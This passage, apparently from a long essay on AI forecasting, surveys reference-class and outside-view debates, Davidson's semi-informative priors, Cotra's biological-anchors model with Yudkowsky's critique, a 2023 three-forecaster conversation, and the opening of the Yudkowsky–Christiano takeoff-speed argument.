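Some commenters thought the real mistake was the word "the", and preferred "an outside view", as Muehlhauser had suggested in 2013. The superforecaster David Manheim had argued along similar lines in *Multitudinous outside views*. (The Good Judgment Project gave the title "superforecaster" to the top 2% of its volunteers each year.)

Manheim asked what Tesla's share price would be in six months. The price was then $1,800, but it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so its recent history was little use. Shares in other carmakers were a worse guide. Very few companies had risen ninefold in a year, and those had little in common with Tesla. Manheim preferred to use options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, because their prices reflect how far traders expect the share to move. He recalled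 in the comments that while other superforecasters built models from past prices, he copied the forecast implied by options and easily beat them. Kokotajlo would call this deference to a market.

Manheim's next example was how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un would live. A demographer might start with North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Someone else might look at Kim's family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. Manheim concluded that "models induce reference classes", meaning that people use a theory they already hold to decide which similarities matter, as in Venn's example of the traveller.

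Manheim guessed that Hanson's reference class for AI would be technologies that were supposed to change everything but had not yet attracted much investment, and that Yudkowsky's might be a much faster version of the evolution of intelligence. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer belongs to the first class. A forecaster who relied on that class in 2020 needed to notice the change and choose another.

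Manheim's answer was to consult several models and the reference classes that come with them. Readers complained that he had not explained how to choose among them, and one offered $100 to anyone who solved the problem by the end of the following year. Another warned that some models overlap heavily. Five reference classes that mostly contain the same inventions provide much less evidence than five independent ones, even if all five give the same answer.

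Manheim expected forecasters to do better on difficult questions by combining reference classes with a causal understanding of the subject than by searching for the perfect class. He did not think better weights would solve the problem. He also warned about elaborate models, because people forecasting COVID deaths would build a detailed simulation, trust its narrow range of results, and then miss badly when schools reopened or treatments improved.

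### Usage after 2021

LessWrong's moderators featured Kokotajlo's post, and many readers agreed that the terms had become muddled. A later reviewer on the site was more critical, saying that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without anyone giving up those words, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's predictions. The reviewer argued that tabooing a word should help people recall why they needed the concept, and that a permanent ban doesn't serve this purpose. The reviewer had also seen people use the slogan "taboo the outside view" in ways that made conversations worse, and suggested that speakers pause before using the term and that listeners ask what it means. Kokotajlo called this version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He suggested that a poll could show whether people had taken the taboo too far.

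The proposal changed some habits, but people still use the terms. The Effective Altruism Forum still files the subject under *Inside vs. outside view*. In a later LessWrong discussion of language models, one participant described tabooing the words as the site's standard, but the phrase "outside view prediction" appeared in the same discussion. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo begins a personal opinion about the nature of agency with "My inside view is", where Kokotajlo would have him write "It seems to me".

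Other writers describe their evidence more directly. One Effective Altruism Forum post contrasts "historical data" with "conceptual analysis". It recommends using the history of earlier technologies to predict how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but not to decide whether AI can do all mental work. The fact that electricity and telephones did not do all mental work is poor evidence about a machine built to think.

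Manheim also argued from history in May 2026. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* cites the damage farming did to people's health and the harsh conditions in early factories, and argues that AI may likewise do serious harm before its benefits arrive. Kokotajlo's term for an argument from a few loosely similar cases is "analogy."

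## Davidson's attempt to forecast AI from base rates alone

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Once a year, this person received a short update on how much effort was going into AI and learned that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson tried to work out what chance this person should give to AGI in the coming years. He published the report three months before Kokotajlo proposed giving up the term "outside view".

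Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He focused on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 because the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

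For AGI, each year is a trial and all have failed so far, so the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which made the chance for 2021 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

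The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, although it seems neutral. Someone applying it in 1956 with one trial per year would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

A reader of Open Philanthropy's announcement defended Laplace's rule, pointing out that the researchers at Dartmouth had been "gloriously optimistic". Davidson replied that he had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and that even these had taken more than 50 years on average. The list left out the many projects that failed.

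### A lower chance on the first trial

Davidson's solution was to replace Laplace's 1/2 with a smaller number, 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's answer again. Davidson's best guess for N was 300, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

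| Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1.5% |

The length of a trial no longer matters if the forecaster adjusts N to match it. For example, a forecaster who thinks there was a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years should set N to 181 for yearly trials or 2,161 for monthly ones. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

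Davidson found that the long record of failed attempts to build AGI is only weak evidence that AGI is far away, though people often argue from it. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/1000, 64 years of failure lower the forecast for a 16-year period only from 1.6% to 1.5%. The low forecast comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, which amounts to expecting in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. The failures lower the forecast more for someone who started out optimistic, and they are a good reason to doubt very short timelines.

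The full formula has one more input, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the original estimate. It gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + n/v). Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote about the reference class problem in 2007, reviewed the report with Jeremy Strasser, and they connected v to reference classes. It should be high if AGI clearly belongs with one set of projects that were about equally difficult, and low if AGI might belong to several sets that differ widely. The formula can therefore reflect doubt about the reference class, but it can't be used to determine which class is right. Davidson mostly set v to 1. Halving it would lower his estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

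### Four reference classes for the first year

Davidson used reference classes to choose the first-year chance. He drew a limit or an estimate from each of four classes rather than picking one, much as Muehlhauser had recommended in 2013.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-year chance | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most informative |
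| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. The list contained only successes, so he used a more cautious estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort.

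For the second reference class, Davidson assumed that history contains two developments on the scale of AGI, though he admitted that it might contain none. AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society, so the chance that it arrives in a given year should be lower than the chance that at least one of them does.

The third class is a check on the method. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one to arrive every 20 years. If the method gave each of the ten a high chance of arriving, it would predict far more breakthroughs than he expected.

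The fourth class had the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and used his judgment to combine them into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. That range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

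### Counting research and computing power instead of years

AGI seems more likely to be developed in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore used a second kind of trial, a 1% increase in the total research done on AI so far. He used percentages because he was uncertain even about the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take.

Davidson set the first-trial chance so that a typical research field would get the same forecast as before. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, whereas the field of AI seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. At that rate, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(300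 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth raises the forecast because it adds future attempts, even though it also adds past failures.

The third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. Davidson expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million, the cost of the 2020 language model GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Together these assumptions imply that computing power would increase between 2,000-fold and 2 million-fold. Some versions of the calculation also used estimates by his colleagues, including Ajeya Cotra, of the computing done by brains and by evolution.

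| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central estimate in the last row, Davidson gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and gave the possibility that AGI can never be built 10%. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI was likely by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

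This updating of weights can have odd effects, such as making a forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 more pessimistic by 2020. Suppose a forecaster starts out 80% confident in Laplace's rule and 20% confident that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 failures in a row, so by 2020 the forecaster should be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible. The chance of AGI by 2036 then drops below 2%. If the forecaster had instead replaced Laplace's rule with a less optimistic one that gave a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance by 2036 would be 6.3%.

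Only the yearly version relies on base rates alone. The other two also extrapolate trends in research and spending, and these trends account for much of the difference between 4% and 8%. Davidson acknowledged that calling all of this an outside view stretched the term slightly.

### Judgments inside the formula

The start date matters less than it seems to. With each year as a trial, moving it from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would cut the forecast to 0.2%, but technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, those before 1956 amounted to 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1%. A late start date matters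 more when the first-trial chance is high. With research as the trial, it raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

The first-trial chance is a much bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the report, points out that the result depends heavily on a subjective choice of reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, didn't think AGI had a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Hanson, another of the report's reviewers, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that mathematical papers often make readers dig for key assumptions.

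Davidson's reviewers also suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. These resemble the prophecies that taw grouped with the singularity in 2010, and using them would give a much lower forecast. Davidson thought AGI was different because a serious research field was trying to build it, most experts thought it possible in principle, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons, but they concern what AGI is and whether it can work, so Davidson, like Venn's traveller, needed some causal knowledge before he could choose a reference class.

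The reader who defended Laplace's rule suspected that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice when he chose his range, since people know AGI is highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work have failed to produce it. Davidson answered that a machine able to do nearly all human labour would have sounded ambitious in 1956 as well. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case it was too low.

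Davidson proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, to see whether its probabilities would have been about right. The report left this test for future research, so the formula's precision is little evidence of its accuracy.

### What the method leaves out

The person in isolation never learns what AI can do. Davidson deliberately left this information out, but he gave examples of forecasts where doing so would be silly, such as predicting the release of the next iPhone when the company has announced the date. His formula is also a poor choice when people can measure their progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

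Knowing a little about the remaining work can change the forecast enormously. If AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, and three of them are still missing after 64 years of effort, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036 and all three a 0.8% chance. The forecast changes much less if the forecaster knows only that at least one breakthrough is still missing. Davidson tried versions with up to 100 required breakthroughs, adjusted to keep the chance of AGI in the first century at about 25%. These raised his yearly forecast from 4.2% to at most 6.9%.

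The AI systems of 2021 were mainly a reason to lower the forecast for the next few years, since they were far from being able to run a company or do scientific research. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would reduce his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

AI has become far more capable since 2020, but the yearly formula records only six more failures. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of it arriving by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%. The forecast has fallen during the fastest progress in the field's history. Measuring trials in computing power instead of years doesn't solve this problem, because each larger model that falls short of AGI still counts as a failure, however capable it is.

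Davidson called the 8% a starting point and suggested that people ask whether the rest of their evidence points to a higher or lower number. He mentioned surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's report as reasons to go higher. He also wrote that the more confident people are in arguments about how AGI will be built, the less they should rely on his result.

The starting estimate can still matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the progress since 2020 is five times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't. Someone who started at 8% should then move to about 30%, someone who started at Davidson's low estimate of 1% to about 5%, and someone who started at his high estimate of 18% to about 52%. The factor of five has to come from a view of how AI works and what it still lacks, and none of the report's reference classes provides it.

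## Cotra's biological anchors and Yudkowsky's objection

In September 2020, six months before Davidson published his priors, his colleague Ajeya Cotra released a draft report of more than 200 pages, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In it she tried to forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computation developers would need to train it and when one of them could afford that computation. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster.

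### Six guesses from biology

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra made six estimates based on biology, the only known source of human-level intelligence. She called these estimates anchors and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be about right.

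| Anchor | What training is supposed to take | Approximate FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does by about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 3 × 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network learning from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network learning from tasks of months or years | 3 × 10³⁶ | 15% |
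| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems did on the way to humans | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI's explainer of the report notes that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. She assumed a network that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, roughly ten times her estimate for the brain, and that learns from about 10¹³ examples. The horizon is how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback takes under a second for someone balancing a broom but may take months for someone running a company. The short horizons ran from one second to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of about 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 32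 gives about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The medium and long horizons have midpoints of about nine hours and one year, and each step up multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

### From computation to dates

Cotra then projected three trends. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2040, and more slowly after that.

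A simplified calculation shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose that hardware prices halve and algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years. There are eight such periods between 2020 and 2040, so each trend contributes a factor of 2⁸, or 256. In 2040, $100 billion would then buy the equivalent of 10¹¹ × 10¹⁷ × 256 × 256, or about 7 × 10³² FLOP, with 2020 algorithms. That is enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have 25% of the weight. By 2050 the same budget would buy the equivalent of about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is also enough for the medium-horizon and genome anchors and brings the total weight to 65%.

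Cotra's own curve rose more gradually because she spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that her curve gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She usually rounded her median to 2050.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from the 15% she gave in 2020) and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for what AI must be able to do. She had pictured AI that could do almost any remote worker's job, especially in science, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. She had also expected AI to need expensive long-horizon training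 to learn new skills quickly, and now doubted that the first transformative systems would need to learn that quickly. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

One of her updates toward later AI puzzled readers. Researchers had found in 2022 that training smaller networks on more data gave better results for the same computation. Cotra's anchors set the network's size by comparison with the brain, so she took the finding to mean that a network of that size would need more data and AI would arrive later. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader objected that developers could still use the old method, so a better one should only bring AI closer. The objection is sound unless the network has to be as large as a brain, and nobody knew whether it did.

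### Why Yudkowsky rejected the anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called such forecasts "the trick that never works". The essay is a series of arguments with imaginary versions of other forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

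Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three things:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much people know about building minds.
3. How much computing power a mind takes to build, given what people know.

Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky thought that knowing nothing about either of the others would ruin the forecast, however carefully someone had studied the retina. One reader replied that computing power still deserved the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few.

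Yudkowsky also denied that people can infer much about an AI's computation from the brain's. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to appear as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought they would find comparing their computation just as absurd if they knew how brains and future AI systems compute.

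In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that he would study energy too if it behaved as computation did. AI had steadily improved as developers used more computation, and it had started to succeed at vision and speech as the amount used came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a good reason to think that computation matters, but a weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of how much is needed, since developers might need a thousand times more or less than the brain suggests.

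Humbali, a character in the essay, treats Moravec's estimate as a base rate and tells everyone who is unsure of their own estimate to move towards it. Yudkowsky replies, as he did in 2008, that the cases have to be similar enough, and that people designing an AI are too unlike evolution producing a brain. Humbali then claims that anyone who might be wrong should at least spread their forecast out, which means moving the median later. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is even more spread out but implies near certainty that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, so a late forecast can be as overconfident as an early one.

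Yudkowsky's most specific criticism concerned algorithms. He argued that if they had only doubled in efficiency every two or three years, someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with about 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used. He doubted this because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks of more than a few layers. More computing power would not have helped them much until they had better methods.

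### Yudkowsky's own reference class

Yudkowsky supported his case with a list of failures. It included Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023, and someone on the internet who calculated that evolution had taken 10⁴³ operations to produce humans. Yudkowsky also cited a joke "law" from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fitted it exactly. Yudkowsky added his own 1999 prediction, that a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020, after Muehlhauser read a draft and thought he should acknowledge it.

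This is a reference class argument in which the class is past AI forecasts, especially those based on biology, and the base rate of success is zero. Yudkowsky had objected in 2010 when taw used a similar argument to dismiss the singularity. He could answer that these forecasts resemble one another far more closely than AI resembles a prophecy. He also said that past failures justify only a scepticism that good arguments can overcome. But he picked the cases himself, there are only a few, and forecasts for later dates cannot have failed yet.

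Karnofsky summarised much of the essay as "Look at the reference class you're in", and did not mind being in it. He considered Moravec's forecast impressive for 1988, when most people thought human-level AI was too far off to bother with. If human-level AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, which he took to be roughly Yudkowsky's own expectation, Moravec would have come much closer than most people at the time. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, later applied a stricter standard. He noted that if such AI arrived in 2037, Moravec's forecast would have been off by about a factor of two, because the wait would have been 49 years instead of the 22 he expected.

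Karnofsky also doubted Platt's law. His own median forecast was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15. A reader fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and it suggested that a forecast made in 2020 would be more than 30 years out. When the reader excluded predictions later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Forecasters have often said "a few decades", but not as precisely as the criticism of Cotra's date implied.

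### The report as a rough upper bound

Karnofsky's main defence was that Yudkowsky had misread what the report was for. He had already argued this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. With enough computation and a few decades of refinement, something like the existing methods would probably produce transformative AI.
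2. Cotra estimated when that much computation would become affordable.
3. If someone finds a cheaper method first, transformative AI will arrive sooner.
4. Her dates are therefore a soft upper bound, meaning that AI will probably arrive by then or earlier.

Yudkowsky rejected the first step, suspecting that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. But he had also argued that Cotra's dates were predictably too late, because people would find methods that needed less compute. His imaginary opponent objected that he couldn't easily hold both views, since if the scaled-up network might never work, the compute it needs doesn't set an upper limit on how long AI will take. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had some merit, but said that we could learn very little from the anchors and that he had separate reasons for expecting AI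 sooner.

Cotra had discussed the idea of a bound in her report. She thought her method would underestimate the chance of transformative AI in the long run, say by 2075, because someone would probably have found another route. She thought it would overestimate the chance in the short run, because developers might have enough computation but lack the data or the time to test their systems. After weighing these and other considerations, she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Readers who took 2050 as her prediction therefore understood her correctly, even if Karnofsky found the figure more useful as a limit.

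An upper bound is most useful to people who think AI is centuries away. Karnofsky agreed that it gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

Alexander was unsure about the report, and subtitled his 2022 review "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He thought the report deserved some weight, because progress in AI had followed computation fairly reliably and human inventions often come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency. But he did not think it should change anyone's mind by much. He cared about the answer partly because Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in the field.

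### Whether the method is an inside view

In 2021 Kokotajlo listed Cotra's model under both "inside view" and "outside view". In the original senses of those terms, it is mainly an inside view. Its central causal claim is that enough computation, used in a suitable way, produces intelligence. The model extrapolates trends in prices, algorithms and spending. It uses the brain and evolution as analogies, since human-level intelligence has evolved only once and a single case doesn't give a base rate.

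Cotra's defenders come closer to an outside view when they compare natural designs with artificial ones. If machines usually come within a factor of a thousand of nature's efficiency, that record gives some reason to think AI will too. The record is evidence about the size of the likely error, but a forecaster still has to decide which feature of the brain to compare. Cotra chose her weights using her own judgment, and someone with a different causal picture could change them substantially.

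### Three forecasters and one model in 2023

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) records a three-hour written conversation in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil tried to find out why they disagreed. Each had forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, had considered about half a dozen ways of forecasting AI in 2020, including surveys, growth curves and Davidson's priors. He had decided Cotra's model was the best and used it as his starting point. But he thought AI would need a few orders of magnitude less computation than she estimated. He had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain, and he expected AI to learn mostly from short tasks, with a little training on long ones at the end.

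By then Cotra had largely adopted Kokotajlo's view of short tasks. She still expected more delays than he did, because companies had been slower than she expected to turn impressive models into useful products. She also thought growth in computation would slow within a few years, once companies could no longer simply buy more chips and had to wait for new factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace nearly all remote workers before that slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

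Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back on a model like theirs and find that it had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of this. To see how his doubt about the model could add 27 years to his median, suppose for illustration that the model gives an 85% chance within 40 years. His overall chance is then 50% if he gives a 15% chance in the case where the model is wrong (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5).

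For that second case, Erdil relied on how long it seems reasonable to wait for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build. This is a loose outside view, since he didn't list such technologies or tally how long they took. When Kokotajlo asked why AI should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300, Erdil said he was mostly giving the odds at which he would intuitively bet.

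The others also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that this was just the planning fallacy, which does not apply to trend extrapolation, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He had corrected for it where he thought it applied. He could easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and said 2027.

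His distinction is reasonable for a curve with decades of data behind it, but less so for a short one, such as the two finished chapters that misled Kahneman's curriculum team. Kokotajlo also had to assume that a trend in computation would lead to AI that could replace remote workers, which Erdil doubted.

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026, and at successive stages of the scenario each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027.

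| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions use AI as a coworker, and it roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

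For the same imagined evidence, Erdil gave far lower estimates than the other two in every row but the last. His estimate jumped there because he thought an AI that could run a company's research would already be AGI. When Cotra said the scenario might mean only the technical work, he said his estimate would be much lower.

Events have moved faster than in Erdil's typical future and more slowly than in Kokotajlo's scenario. Erdil had pictured AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year in ten. AI won gold in less than two years, and by late 2026 OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $30 billion a year. But superintelligence did not arrive in 2026, and people still direct AI research.

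Cotra changed her mind again. In an early 2025 comment on the conversation, she wrote that AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had also started to defer heavily to engineers who worked with the newest AI systems every day, and relied on them more than on her own timelines model.

### The assumption that failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) argues that Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data to check the inputs to Cotra's model and to Davidson's 2023 extension of it. Both models predicted spending and hardware prices quite well. But Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. Both models also missed a smaller effect, that companies would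 run each training session for longer.

Computation and algorithms together improved AI training by a factor of 10.7 a year, against an expected 3.6. Over five years, the measured rate compounds to a 140,000-fold increase and the expected rate to a 600-fold one. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI at roughly 12 orders of magnitude under Cotra's assumptions. Developers would close it in about 12 years at the measured rate, rather than about 22 at the expected rate. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

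Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She slowed the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than on a task as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have more left to discover, than on easy ones like that test, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Even the original 16-month halving time, a gain of about 1.7 times a year, would have been too slow.

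The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that such an elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs, and had mentioned the algorithm estimate only briefly. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that the model was overconfident because Cotra had put wide ranges on the anchors but used single values for the rates of improvement. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

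Yudkowsky was partly right. Cotra's forecast went wrong in estimating the growth of knowledge, which he had said was much harder to graph than the growth of hardware. He was also right that her dates were too late. But he expected a new approach to make her calculation obsolete, and Alexander finds that none has done so. The main change since 2020 was that developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, which Alexander considers too small to count as a new approach. Models descended from GPT-3 also kept improving long after the point where Yudkowsky suspected they would level off, although developers added new training methods that his prediction did not cover.

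Nobody can yet check the anchors themselves, because AI has not made the world economy grow ten times faster. Alexander thinks they fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but the remaining distance is an impression. He also notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what forecasters now expect. This is weak support for the model, because some of those forecasters, including Kokotajlo, built their own forecasts on it.

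## Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff, and their Mathematical Olympiad bet

Cotra's report was about when transformative AI would arrive. In an earlier essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had asked what the few years before its arrival would be like. He expected AI to be transforming the economy well before anyone built a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until an AI suddenly overwhelmed it. In the autumn of 2021 they argued about this in a series of online chats, some with Cotra. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcripts.

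### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano was predicting a period of growth about six times as fast as today's.

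He called this a slow takeoff, although it would be the fastest economic change in history. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but nobody would want to ski down. In the model he reviews, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

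Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weaker version of a technology is easier to build than a stronger one, so people usually build it first.
2. An AI slightly weaker than a world-transforming one would have almost as large an effect.
3. Such an AI would be worth a fortune, so companies will build it as soon as they can.
4. AI will therefore have enormous effects for years before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system.

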